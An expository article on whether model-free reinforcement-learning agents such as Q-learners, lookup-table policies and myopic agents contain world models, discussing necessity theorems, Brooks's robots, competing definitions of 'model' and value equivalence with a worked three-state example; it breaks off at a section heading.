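# Do model-free policies count as world models? Q-functions, lookup tables, myopic agents and the limits of necessity theorems

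## Policies, values, models and the claim that competence requires a model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn how to act from the consequences of their actions. An agent is anything that repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and ends up in a new state. Researchers commonly divide agents by what they learn. A model-based agent estimates how its environment responds to actions and uses that estimate to plan. A model-free agent learns which actions lead to reward, or how much reward they bring, without explicitly estimating how the environment responds.

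Several recent theorems put this division in doubt. Roughly, they show that an agent that performs well enough on a wide enough range of tasks must contain a model of its world, whether or not anyone built one in. "Model-free" would then describe how an agent learned, but not whether it ended up with a model. Yet some things that act well, such as a table of numbers or a list of instructions, seem to have no room for a model. Whether the theorems apply to these cases depends on how much competence they require and on what counts as a model.

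### States, actions and values

A controlled Markov process consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function P(s′|s,a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which several later papers extend or answer, uses this setting. It assumes that the process is finite, that its transition probabilities do not change over time, that every state can be reached from every other through some sequence of actions, and that the agent has at least two actions and observes the full state.

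A process with three states and two actions illustrates most of the important points. From s1, action a leads to s3 with probability 0.8 and to s2 with probability 0.2. Action b leads to s3 with probability 0.4 and to s2 with probability 0.6, so it is the worse choice for reaching s3. From s2, a leads back to s1 and b stays in s2. From s3, both actions lead to s1.

So far there is nothing to aim at. A reward function r(s) supplies an aim by attaching a payment to each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later payments count for less. The agent's task is to maximise the expected value of

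r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the payment for the present step, r₁ the payment for the next, and so on. In the example each step begun in s3 pays 1, every other step pays nothing, and γ is 0.5.

A policy π is a rule that gives an action for each state, π(s) = a, or more generally for each history of states and actions. Its value vπ(s) is the expected total discounted reward from s onwards for an agent that follows it. The Q-function is a finer-grained relative of the value: Qπ(s,a) is the expected total for an agent that takes a in s, whatever the policy recommends there, and follows π afterwards. In symbols,

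Qπ(s,a) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) vπ(s′),

with the sum running over all next states s′. An asterisk marks the case in which the agent acts optimally afterwards. The optimal value of a state is the Q∗ of its best action, which gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

v∗(s) = max over a of [ r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v∗(s′) ].

v∗ appears on both sides, so the equations, one per state, must be solved together. In the example, waiting in s2 gives no reward, so the best action there is a, and v∗(s2) = ½v∗(s1). A step from s3 gives reward 1 and leads to s1, so v∗(s3) = 1 + ½v∗(s1). In s1 the better action is a, because it is more likely to reach s3, so v∗(s1) = ½[0.8 v∗(s3) + 0.2 v∗(s2)]. Substituting gives v∗(s1) = 0.4 + ¼v∗(s1), so v∗(s1) = 8/15, v∗(s2) = 4/15 and v∗(s3) = 19/15.

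| State | Q∗ of action a | Q∗ of action b | v∗ | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 8/15 | 5/15 | 8/15 | a |
| s2 | 4/15 | 2/15 | 4/15 | a |
| s3 | 19/15 | 19/15 | 19/15 | either |

Regret is the amount by which an agent falls short of the best achievable, v∗(s) − vπ(s), or, as a fraction of the optimum, 1 − vπ(s)/v∗(s). Take an agent that always chooses b in s1 and otherwise acts well. Solving the same equations with b in place of a gives it a value of 4/15 from s1, half the optimum. (The table shows 5/15 for b because Q∗ supposes a single lapse, with optimal action ever after.)

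An agent with one fixed reward effectively has one task. Richens and colleagues study agents that take instructions, which they represent with a goal-conditioned policy, π(h,ψ) = a, that takes a history h and a goal ψ and returns an action. A goal may be to reach some state at the next step, to reach it eventually, or to complete a sequence of such sub-goals. It may also offer a choice between sequences. Goal depth is the number of sub-goals that must be completed in order. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot is told either to repair a machine through a fixed sequence of operations or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The robot may choose either option, and its score is its probability of completing one or the other.

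Competence then means a bound on the failure rate δ. For every goal in a stated set, the agent's chance of success must satisfy

P(success | π) ≥ (1 − δ) × the best achievable chance.

Suppose the agent is in s1 and is told to reach s3 at the next step. Action a succeeds with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.4, so an agent that picks b has a failure rate of at least 0.5. If the target is s2 instead, b is the right choice, because it succeeds with probability 0.6 and a with probability 0.2.

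### Enough for good action, or required for it

Someone who knows the transition function and the reward can find the best policy by calculation alone, without acting in the environment. One method is to start by guessing that every state is worth zero, then repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to the guesses. In the example, the estimate for s1 is 0.4 after two rounds and 0.5 after four, and it converges to 8/15. If the reward moves from s3 to s2, the same transition function can be used to calculate a new policy without new experience. The new policy is to take b in s1, and on reaching s2 to take b again and stay there. This is planning, and it shows that a model *suffices* for good action, within limits. The rules of chess fit on a page, but the game has far too many positions for anyone to finish the calculation. And, as Richens and colleagues note, an agent that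 plans can do no better than the accuracy of its model permits.

An agent can also learn those values without planning. Q-learning, the textbook model-free method, starts with arbitrary numbers Q(s,a) and corrects them as the agent acts. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in s′, the agent moves Q(s,a) slightly towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in s′, as currently estimated. It then discards the transition. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the corrections shrink at a suitable rate, the numbers converge on Q∗. In the three-state example, the agent ends up with six numbers, none of which estimates a transition probability, and acts exactly as well as the planner.

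Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, distinguishes the claim that a model is enough for competent action from the claim that competent action requires one. The classical results of control theory show how to build an optimal controller around a world model or a running estimate of a hidden state, but they do not show that a controller without these must do worse. A single working planner shows that a model can be enough. No number of them can prove that every competent agent has a model, and one competent agent without a model would refute that claim. So in the familiar argument that capable agents plan, that planning takes a model, and that capable agents therefore have models, the first premise already contains most of the conclusion.

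Results of the stronger kind are called selection theorems, after the research programme that johnswentworth (2021) proposed in *Selection Theorems* on the forum LessWrong. A selection theorem shows that any agent meeting some standard of performance must have a certain internal feature. The name reflects the idea that evolution and machine training both select for good performance, so the agents that survive selection will have whatever features good performance requires. Attempts to prove such results go back at least to the good regulator theorem of 1970.

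A theorem that competence requires a model has to specify a standard of performance, because some tasks demand nothing of the agent. If every action succeeds, an agent that always takes the same action is competent. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between situations its goals never test. Whether competence requires a model therefore can't be answered until the tasks are specified, and much of the disagreement comes from people having different tasks in mind.

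### Brooks's robots

The best-known case against the claim that competence requires a model comes from the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks. *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) describes mobile robots built from many small units running in parallel. Each unit senses and acts on the world directly, and no central description of the surroundings passes between them. The approach's slogan, "The world is its own best model," appears in a companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason*.

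Brooks was reacting to robots such as Shakey, built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, which sensed their surroundings, built a model, used it to plan a route and then moved. They were very slow, even in static rooms that their builders had prepared for them, and they spent most of their computing time on perception and building the model. Brooks concluded that a complete internal model is impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. A robot can look again whenever it needs information, and what it sees will be up to date.

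A robot called Herbert wandered around looking for soda cans, picked one up and brought it back to where it had started. Herbert kept no record of anything for longer than three seconds, and its behaviour-producing units did not communicate with one another. After the can-finding unit had lined the robot up with a can, the arm's units, which monitored the wheels, detected that they had stopped and began to move the arm. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and the rest of the sequence would run as usual. To get home, the robot followed rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left", with one set of rules for open fingers and another for fingers holding a can. Herbert did not plan paths or build a map, though onlookers thought it was doing both.

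Herbert is good evidence that a robot can do without a stored map on an errand that seems to need one, but weaker evidence that the system had no knowledge of the building. A rule to turn left at a southbound door brings a robot home only in a building where home lies that way, and Herbert's rules worked because its designers had carefully written them to retrace the route. The rules therefore contained some information about the building, though not in a form that anyone would call a floor plan.

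Brooks's position was also less absolute than the slogan. He rejected the charge that he wanted no representation at all, and he allowed partial models fitted to particular tasks. Another robot from the laboratory, Toto, built up a network of landmarks as it explored, compared its predictions of where it was with what it detected, and used the network to find short routes. Brooks objected to a central model that a separate planner consults. He was cautious about necessity, holding that neither side was entitled to assume it and that, for some time, the most anyone could show was that a given approach sufficed. He believed that his own approach would eventually cover human intelligence too, but called this an empirical question.

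Richens and colleagues cite Brooks as the source of the view that all intelligent behaviour can arise without learned models, and they grant that the success of model-free agents at a wide range of tasks has largely supported it. Under the heading "No model-free path to general agents", they argue that the view fails for general agents. Their theorem implies that the policy of any agent with a bounded failure rate on sufficiently deep goals determines an approximation of the transition function. They conclude that learning to be this flexible amounts to learning a model.

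The two positions conflict less directly than the slogans suggest. The theorem concerns agents that do well on a whole family of goals, whereas Herbert had one task and took no instructions. Herbert is therefore not a counterexample, and the theorem does not show that Herbert needed a map. The two sides also define a model differently. Brooks means something a machine builds, keeps and consults, while Richens and colleagues count whatever one can recover from the agent's choices and say explicitly that they have not shown the agent using it to plan. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that the term "world model" is still loosely defined and observes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

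Three kinds of agent test the limits of this view. An agent with a Q-function chooses by comparing numbers like the six in the table above. The Bellman equation computes these numbers from the transition function, but combines it with rewards and discounting. A lookup-table policy holds less information. For the three-state example it need only read "s1: a; s2: a; s3: a", which contains no quantities and requires no computation beyond retrieval. Its entries are still optimal, and a longer table could have an entry for every combination of state and goal. A myopic agent is competent only at goals settled by the state immediately after its action, such as going from s1 to s3 in one step. It can carry out any such instruction as well as any agent could, and Richens and colleagues exempt it from their conclusion.

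## What can be meant by saying that an agent has a model

Others besides Brooks and Richens et al. disagree about what counts as a model. Four standards cover most of what people mean. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are that the agent holds something that yields the right choices, that its behavior reveals how its environment works, that it contains internal states that correspond to the environment, and that it acts on the basis of that correspondence.

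### Four standards

An object m is a *decision-sufficient* model for a set of tasks if some rule D turns it into good choices:

D(m, s, ψ) is a best action in s, for every state s and every task ψ in the set.

(One can relax "best" to a bounded failure rate.) Prediction is not part of this definition. In the three-state process of the previous section, action a reaches the rewarding state s3 from s1 with probability 0.8 and action b with probability 0.4. The table "s1: a; s2: a; s3: a" is decision-sufficient for the single task of collecting that reward. So is a false transition function in which a always leads from s1 to s3 and b always leads to s2, because an agent that planned with it would choose the same actions. If we added a column of invented next states to the table, the choices would stay right as long as D ignored that column. The result would be a degenerate model, whose predictions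 are arbitrary.

Good prediction does not guarantee good choices either. An encoder compresses an agent's observations into an internal code. Zhu gives the example of an encoder that produces the same code whatever the agent observes. The agent can then predict its next code perfectly, but the code is useless for choosing actions.

A model is *recoverable* if someone could work out the transition function from the agent's behaviour alone. Formally, there is a procedure R such that, for every environment in a stated class and every policy π that reaches a stated level of competence there,

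|R(π)(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)| ≤ ε for all s, a and s′.

R must work for every environment. If it had to work for only one, it could ignore the policy and print the correct probabilities, and any agent would pass. Since R is not given the environment, whatever it gets right must come from the policy. The three-entry table fails this test because action a is the best choice in s1 whenever the probability of reaching s3 is above 0.4, so the table would be the same whether that probability were 0.41 or 1.

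Richens and colleagues use the recoverable standard. Their procedure takes only the policy as input and queries it with choices between goals. They call learning a competent goal-conditioned policy "informationally equivalent" to learning the transition function, and they say they draw no deeper conclusion about what the agent knows.

A model that can be recovered from an agent need not exist anywhere inside it. Suppose a perfect planner fills in a huge table with an action for every goal and every history up to some length, and an agent acts by looking up entries. Together, the entries can determine the transition function closely. But no part of the agent represents a next state or a probability, and anyone who wants the probabilities has to calculate them by comparing entries.

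For a model to be *represented*, something inside the agent must correspond to the world. Let z be the agent's internal state, such as the activations of a neural network, and let φ(s) be a description of the world's state, such as a robot's position on a floor plan. Then there must be a simple function g, and a component T of the agent that takes an internal state and an action and returns a next internal state, such that

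g(z) = φ(s), and g(T(z,a)) has the same distribution as φ(s′),

where s′ is the state that follows s and a in the world. The equation on the left means that the internal state tracks the world. The condition on the right means that the agent can also run the world forward. Many researchers require only the tracking. Richens and colleagues explicitly set that usage aside, because an agent cannot plan with a description of the present alone.

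An agent could satisfy both conditions without using its model to choose actions. For instance, it could have an accurate simulator that it never runs and act from a table instead. Some real systems come close to this. Zhu describes Fast-WAM, which learns to predict video frames and actions together but can skip the frames when it acts and still perform about as well as systems that generate both. When it skips them, frame prediction plays no part in computing its actions, although the representations it learned by predicting frames during training may well do so.

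A represented model is *used* if changing it changes the agent's choices as a change in the world would. Replace z with another internal state z*, one that stands for a different world state s*. The agent should now do what it would do in s*:

π(z*) = π(s*) whenever g(z*) = φ(s*).

The corresponding test for dynamics is to alter T. An agent that plans with a stored transition table passes. If someone edits the table so that the probability of reaching s3 by taking a in s1 drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the agent switches to b, which would be the right choice if the world had changed in that way.

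These standards are only roughly ordered, because a model that an agent represents is not always recoverable from its behaviour. An agent might contain an excellent simulator but plan so badly with it that its behaviour reveals little about the environment. Richens and colleagues concede that their procedure may underestimate what such an agent knows, and that examining its activations could succeed where the procedure fails.

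### Ruling out trivial models

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a careful account of what it takes for a neural network to represent and use a model. They look at the network's internals and do not infer a model from perfect performance. They point out that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, but that it would be unhelpful to say the program had a model of the game.

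In one scheme, a world state w produces an input x, such as a camera image, which a network turns into activations z and then an output y. The activations contain a world model if there are functions g and φ such that g(z) = φ(w) for every w. This means that g recovers from the activations the same description that φ gives of the world directly. For a robot vacuum cleaner, w is a real living room and φ(w) is the robot's place on a simplified floor plan. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) also addresses the lack of a precise definition, using a framework of latent variables, the unobserved quantities that generate the data.

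Without further conditions, every network would satisfy the definition, because one could take any function g and define φ(w) as whatever g returns. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. The usual choice for g is a linear function, a weighted sum of activations. φ is harder to restrict because nobody can describe a living room mathematically. Li and colleagues suggest accepting any description that a person can readily understand, but admit that this is vague.

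Two further conditions exclude models that are already in the data or required by the task. A model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input. Counts of which words occur near each other, for example, already contain a rough linear map of facts such as which capital belongs to which country. A linear map of geography inside a language model may therefore come from the data, and Li and colleagues say that more work would be needed to show that the network learned it. A model is *emergent* only if no simple function could compute it from the output. If a network's task is to report the sentiment of a text, a representation of sentiment in its activations is therefore not emergent.

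Agents like those in the previous section observe the full state of their environment. Because such an agent receives the state as input, no representation of the state can meet the condition on learning. The agent could non-trivially represent only the transition function, and Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work. Their criteria therefore hardly overlap with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, and an agent could pass either test and fail the other.

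The remaining criteria concern how a model is used. Li and colleagues call a model *causal* if it determines some varying aspect of the output, and *causally complete* if it determines the whole output. Their main example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Researchers found a single neuron in it that tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron is a causal model of the reviewer's sentiment, but not a causally complete one, because sentiment alone does not determine the next character. A model is *local* if it works only for some states of the world. Li and colleagues speculate that a local model is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. If they are right, whether such a system has a model will often depend on the input.

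Richens and colleagues argue that if we expect an agent to adapt sensibly when someone alters its representation, we are already assuming that it performs well under interventions, which is nearly the same as assuming that it has a causal world model. This is a fair objection to an argument that takes sensible adaptation as a premise. It has less force against an experiment like the one on the sentiment neuron, because changing the neuron might have left the text the same.

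### Three meanings of "model-free"

The meaning of "model-free" is also unsettled. The usual textbook definition of a model is anything that mimics the environment or allows inferences about how it will behave, and a method is model-free if it does not plan with one. Hester and Stone instead call an algorithm model-free if its updates come directly from experience, and model-based if they come from a learned model.

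In *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006) doubted that anyone could state a hard and fast rule for separating model-free from model-based algorithms. They chose a definition based on memory, which they called "crisp, if somewhat unintuitive". An algorithm is model-free if its memory always grows more slowly than S²A, the number of entries in a full transition table for S states and A actions. For a thousand states and two actions, the transition table has two million entries and the Q-function has two thousand.

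They proved a performance guarantee for Delayed Q-learning, an algorithm that is model-free by this definition. It stores a few numbers for each pair of state and action, and changes an estimate only after gathering a batch of experiences. With high probability, the number of steps on which it acts noticeably worse than the optimum grows roughly as SA, whereas the best earlier guarantee grew as S²A. The algorithm has too little memory to hold an arbitrary transition function. So for a single fixed reward, an agent can learn to act nearly optimally in any finite environment of this kind without holding a complete predictive model.

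However, classifying agents by how much memory they use gives odd results in sparse environments. On a grid with S squares and A actions, where each move can lead to at most four neighbouring squares, a complete list of transitions has at most 4SA entries. A planner built for such grids could store an exact model and still count as model-free.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, object that counting table entries offers little insight into algorithms that use neural networks or other approximations. They start from a fixed set of candidate functions, such as possible Q-functions, and call an algorithm model-free if it uses information about a state x only through the numbers g(x,a) that each candidate g assigns to x and an action a.

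This restriction can greatly increase the number of attempts a learner needs. Sun and colleagues construct a family of environments that resemble combination locks. The agent makes a series of two-way choices, only one sequence earns the reward, and the final state marks every wrong choice. A learner that sees this state and knows how locks of this family work can work out the whole combination after one attempt. A learner that sees only the values of the candidate Q-functions can tell only whether the lock opened. With 20 choices there are more than a million sequences, and this learner can do little better than try them one by one.

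The restriction has no effect in small environments where the states fit in a table and every possible Q-function is a candidate. For each state, one candidate gives 1 to that state and 0 to all others, so the candidates' values identify the state exactly. Sun and colleagues note that their definition excludes nothing in this case, so even a planner with a full transition table counts as model-free.

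The disagreement shows up in algorithms that replay stored experience. DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks, stores transitions in a memory and draws on them repeatedly, which Q-learning in its simplest form does not do. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) define planning as using more computation, without new data, to improve predictions or behaviour. Replay fits this definition. For a state and action that the agent has already tried, the memory may be indistinguishable from an accurate deterministic model, but it cannot make predictions for states that it does not contain. They say that DQN fits their template for model-based learning if one stretches the word "model". In *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay*, Vanseijen and Sutton (2015) likewise observe that one can regard the stored experiences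 as the model or as a way to avoid having one.

Performance does not always distinguish an agent that replays stored experience from one that uses a learned model, either. On Atari video games, van Hasselt and colleagues compared a replaying agent with one that had learned a neural-network model of the game. The replaying agent scored higher with less experience and less computation.

The verdicts for a finite environment, with every Q-function allowed as a candidate, are as follows.

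| Criterion | Q-learning that discards transitions | Q-learning that keeps and replays every transition | Planner with a full transition table |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the updates | model-free | model-free, unless the store counts as a model | model-based |
| Memory | model-free | not model-free | not model-free |
| Access to states | model-free | model-free | model-free |

A limit on the size of the replay memory would change the middle verdict back to model-free, with the same update rule.

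All three criteria classify learning algorithms and do not determine what the finished agent contains. Q-learning and planning can produce the same Q-function, as they do in the three-state process. We therefore need the four standards, rather than the agent's history, to decide whether that Q-function counts as a model.

### A wide definition or a narrow one

Zhu, writing in October 2026, favours a wide definition. A world model is any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. Many policies would qualify. Zhu also gives a formal reason for treating policies and models together. A policy predicts an action from the history h and the task ψ, so one can call it an "action model". It is one factor in the joint probability of the next action and the next observation o′:

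p(o′, a | h, ψ) = π(a | h, ψ) × p(o′ | h, a, ψ).

The other factor predicts the action's consequences. A single network can learn both factors by predicting records of observations and actions piece by piece, much as language models predict text.

This equation holds for any policy combined with any environment, so it does not show that a policy contains a model. In the three-state process, one factor is the agent's choice of a in s1 and the other is the 0.8 chance that a leads to s3. The 0.8 could be changed to 0.1 without changing the policy. The two factors constrain each other only if the agent is competent, because taking a would then be a mistake. Zhu claims only that effective decision-making "often" requires an agent to capture relevant aspects of its environment implicitly, and still treats modelling the world and learning a policy as distinct capabilities.

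A better argument for a wide definition is that any narrower one looks arbitrary. A longer list of rules than Herbert's, covering more errands, would carry more information about the building, and there is no obvious rule at which the list becomes a map. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result about models that give the right Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. As the set grows, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. A purely decision-sufficient model and a full simulator would then be two ends of one scale.

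A wide definition of "model" can make the necessity claim empty. Being competent means making the right choices, so if having a model means only having something that yields those choices, "every competent agent has a model" is true by definition, and no discovery about any agent could count against it. Richens and colleagues make a similar complaint about the good regulator theorem, under which a regulator's policy counts as a model of the system it controls. That policy may assign the same action to every state, so they do not accept it as meaningful evidence of a model. They also note that one may be able to fit beliefs and preferences to an agent that acts at random, although nobody would conclude that acting at random requires a world model.

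A defender of the wide definition can reply that the interesting question is how much of a model an agent has. It may be trivial that every competent agent has *some* model, but the claim that an agent competent at a certain range of goals has a model accurate to within ε is not trivial and could be false. This reply works, but it gives up decision-sufficiency as the test. Accuracy here means closeness to the true transition function, and someone has to be able to recover an estimate of that function from the agent. The wide view therefore needs the recoverable standard for its necessity claim to have any content.

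Those who favour a narrow definition usually care about how a system works. Li and colleagues argue that the heated debates are about this, and often about whether good performance will carry over to situations unlike those tested. A table of tic-tac-toe moves and a program that applies the rules give the same answers on an ordinary board, but only the program could be extended to a larger board by changing a number. For a model to help explain how an agent works, it must at least be represented in the agent. If the agent acts as it does *because* of its model, it must also use the model, and Brooks's argument against central models was about this use.

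The narrow view limits what a theorem can prove. Over any fixed number of steps in a finite environment, a large enough table can reproduce every choice a planner would make. The table represents no model, yet it performs identically to the planner, which uses one. A theorem that assumes only good performance therefore cannot show that an agent represents a model, let alone that it uses one. Showing this requires a further assumption about how the agent is built, such as a limit on its memory.

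## What a Q-function says about the world

The six Q-values of the three-state process were calculated from its transition function. The Q-values alone do not determine that function, because almost any transition function fits them if the rewards can be adjusted. Also knowing the rewards and the discount factor narrows the possibilities a great deal, and sometimes determines the transition function exactly.

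### Value equivalence

A model here means a pair (r̃, P̃) of a reward function and a transition function, either of which may be false. Planning with a model consists of repeated Bellman updates. The update for a policy π takes any function v, which is a guess at what each state is worth, and returns

T_π v(s) = Σ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ].

This is what s is worth to an agent that follows π for one step and then collects v. (The reward may now depend on the action as well as the state.) Grimm and colleagues call a model value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

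T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V,

where T̃ is the update computed with the model. Their motive was practical. A model with limited capacity cannot get everything right, and one trained to predict next states spends capacity on details that never affect a plan. They prove that the best predictor in a limited class of models can fail to be value equivalent even when the class contains a model that is.

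A few policies are enough to make this requirement strict, since with two actions, "always a" and "always b" can stand in for every policy. The functions in V matter more. If the reward is fixed, each function added to V imposes one more linear equation on the transition probabilities of each state and action, unless it is a weighted sum of functions already in V. Grimm and colleagues show that, with m independent policies and k independent functions, the set of value-equivalent transition functions has dimension at most |S|(|S||A| − mk), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For the three-state process, this bound is zero with two policies and three functions, leaving only the true transition function.

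The follow-up paper *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) drops the arbitrary functions and calls a model *proper value equivalent* for a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same value function in the model as in the environment. This requirement is weaker because the update for each policy has to be right only for that policy's own value function. Many models can satisfy it even when the set contains every policy. For example, if the background of an image never affects the reward, the background can change in any way in the model. But if a model meets the requirement for every policy, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment.

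### A false model with the right values

Suppose that someone has Q∗, and therefore v∗, but knows nothing about transitions. They pick any state z, let every action in every state lead to z with certainty, and set the rewards to

r̃(s,a) = Q∗(s,a) − γ v∗(z).

This is a degenerate model in the sense of the previous section, but its optimal values are correct. Putting v∗ into the model's Bellman equation gives

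max over a of [ r̃(s,a) + γ v∗(z) ] = max over a of Q∗(s,a) = v∗(s).

So v∗ solves the equation, and it is the only solution because γ is below 1. The model's Q-function is r̃(s,a) + γ v∗(z), which equals Q∗(s,a), so the best actions in the model are the best actions in the environment.

The model is also value equivalent for all policies when v∗ is the only function in V. For any policy π,

T̃_π v∗(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q∗(s,a) = T_π v∗(s),

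where the second step is just the definition of Q∗.

In the three-state process, v∗(s1) is 8/15 and γ is 0.5, so when z = s1, the reward for each action is its Q-value minus 4/15.

| State and action | True reward and next state | Degenerate model |
|---|---|---|
| s1, a | 0; s3 (0.8) or s2 (0.2) | 4/15; s1 |
| s1, b | 0; s3 (0.4) or s2 (0.6) | 1/15; s1 |
| s2, a | 0; s1 | 0; s1 |
| s2, b | 0; s2 | −2/15; s1 |
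| s3, either | 1; s1 | 1; s1 |

In this model, an agent that keeps taking a in s1 stays there and earns 4/15 at every step. With discounting, that adds up to 8/15, which is the correct value, but the model's account of how the agent earns it is entirely wrong. The rows for s3 and for a in s2 are true only because those actions actually lead to s1. With a different z, those rows would also be false, and the values would not change.

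Any transition function P̃ is consistent with Q∗ if the rewards are set to Q∗(s,a) − γ Σ P̃(s′|s,a) v∗(s′). Q∗ alone therefore rules out no transition function, as long as rewards may depend on the action. If rewards are known to depend only on the state, as in the original example, then two actions' Q-values can differ only because of where the actions lead. In s1 the Q-values differ by 3/15, so the state that follows a must be worth 6/15 more on average than the state that follows b, which rules out a model in which both actions lead to z.

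The degenerate model fails stricter tests. If V also includes the function that is zero everywhere, the Bellman update of that function is the immediate reward, which for a in s1 is 4/15 in the model but 0 in the true environment. The model also fails proper value equivalence over all policies. The policy that always takes b in s1 has a true value of 4/15 there, but in the model it earns 1/15 at every step, for a total value of 2/15.

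Grimm and colleagues argue that proper value equivalence over all deterministic policies is the weakest requirement of this kind that guarantees good planning. If the requirement leaves out even one policy, and that policy is the only optimal one, a model may meet the requirement and still misjudge that policy. The degenerate model fails the full requirement but still yields the optimal policy. This doesn't contradict their argument, because their guarantee covers every model that meets the requirement, and the degenerate model is a single model whose rewards were computed from Q∗. Planning with it therefore recovers only what Q∗ already provides.

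### What the values reveal to someone who knows the reward

If the true reward and discount factor are known, the Bellman equation can be rearranged:

Σ P(s′|s,a) v∗(s′) = [ Q∗(s,a) − r(s) ] / γ.

Everything on the right is known, and so are the values v∗(s′) on the left. Q∗ therefore fixes the expected value of the next state, which gives one linear equation for each state and action. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, points out that designers often choose the reward and discount factor by hand, so it is reasonable to assume both are known. However, a Q-learning agent keeps no record of the rewards, so an observer needs the reward function as well as the agent's table to use these equations.

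When actions have deterministic outcomes, one equation can be enough to identify the next state. Suppose that in s1 action a always leads to s3 and b always leads to s2. The optimal values of s1, s2 and s3 are then 2/3, 1/3 and 4/3, and the Q-value of a in s1 is 2/3. The state that a leads to must therefore have value (2/3 − 0)/0.5 = 4/3, and only s3 does. The same calculation gives the correct next state for every other action, so the Q-function and the reward together determine the whole transition function.

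This method tolerates small errors in the estimated values. Adamczyk proves that when every two states differ in value by more than δ, the next state can still be identified if each estimate is within δ/(2/γ + 2) of the true value. In this example the smallest gap between state values is 1/3, so the method still works with errors just under 1/18.

The method fails when two states have the same value. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a single reward at the goal. The value of a square is then γ^d, where d is its distance from the goal, so the Q-values show whether a move brings the agent closer but do not distinguish between squares that are equally far away. The paper proves that rewards drawn at random from a continuous range avoid such ties with probability one. But a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, which is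 a very common choice, does produce them.

When outcomes are uncertain, one equation is usually too few. For action a in s1, the expected value of the next state is 16/15. Writing p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the probabilities of landing in s1, s2 and s3, we have

8p₁ + 4p₂ + 19p₃ = 16, with p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1.

If the agent never lands in s2, p₃ must be 8/11, or about 0.73. If it never stays in s1, p₃ must be 0.8, the true value. Every value in between is also possible. Doing the same for the other actions gives the following.

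| State and action | Expected value of next state | What Q∗ and the reward allow | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, a | 16/15 | P(s3) from 8/11 to 0.8 | 0.8 |
| s1, b | 10/15 | P(s3) from 2/11 to 0.4 | 0.4 |
| s2, a | 8/15 | P(s1) from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| s2, b | 4/15 | P(s2) = 1 | 1 |
| s3, either | 8/15 | P(s1) from 0 to 1 | 1 |

The equation constrains some transitions much more than others. It fully determines where action b leads from s2, because s2 is the least valuable state and the average can be that low only if b always leads there. It barely constrains where action a leads from s2. Action a always leads to s1, but the equation would also hold if it never did, because a suitable mixture of s2 and s3 has the same average value.

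The policy alone shows only that a is the better action in s1. So a Q-function with a known reward can give more information about the world than a policy, but generally less than a transition function.

Letcher and colleagues describe each goal's value function as a probe, meaning a known function whose average under the unknown transition probabilities is also known. They prove that, for almost every choice of rewards, Q-functions for as many goals as there are states determine the transition function completely. If we know which N states an action can reach, N − 1 goals are enough. So one Q-function is enough to find the probability of 0.8 if we know that a in s1 leads only to s2 or s3.

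In the three-state process, the values of several policies for the *same* reward can also determine the transition probabilities. The values of a policy that takes a in s1 and waits in s2 give a second equation, 3p₃ − 2p₂ = 2, and only the true probabilities satisfy both equations. But Letcher and colleagues prove that this does not work in general once there are four or more states. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of three states that the agent can never leave, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step. If we move 0.1 of probability from each of the states with rewards 0 and 2 to the state with reward 1, the average reward stays the same, and so does every Q-value, for every policy and discount factor.

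These results matter for MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that MuZero's training compares predicted rewards, values and policies with targets, but the transition function has no target of its own. Training on rewards rules out the invented rewards of the degenerate model, but it never checks predicted next states against real ones. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. Even so, correct values aren't guaranteed. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that sample-based training objectives of this family are uncalibrated when the model is stochastic, so minimising them need not lead to the correct model.

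### Which differences between states a Q-function keeps

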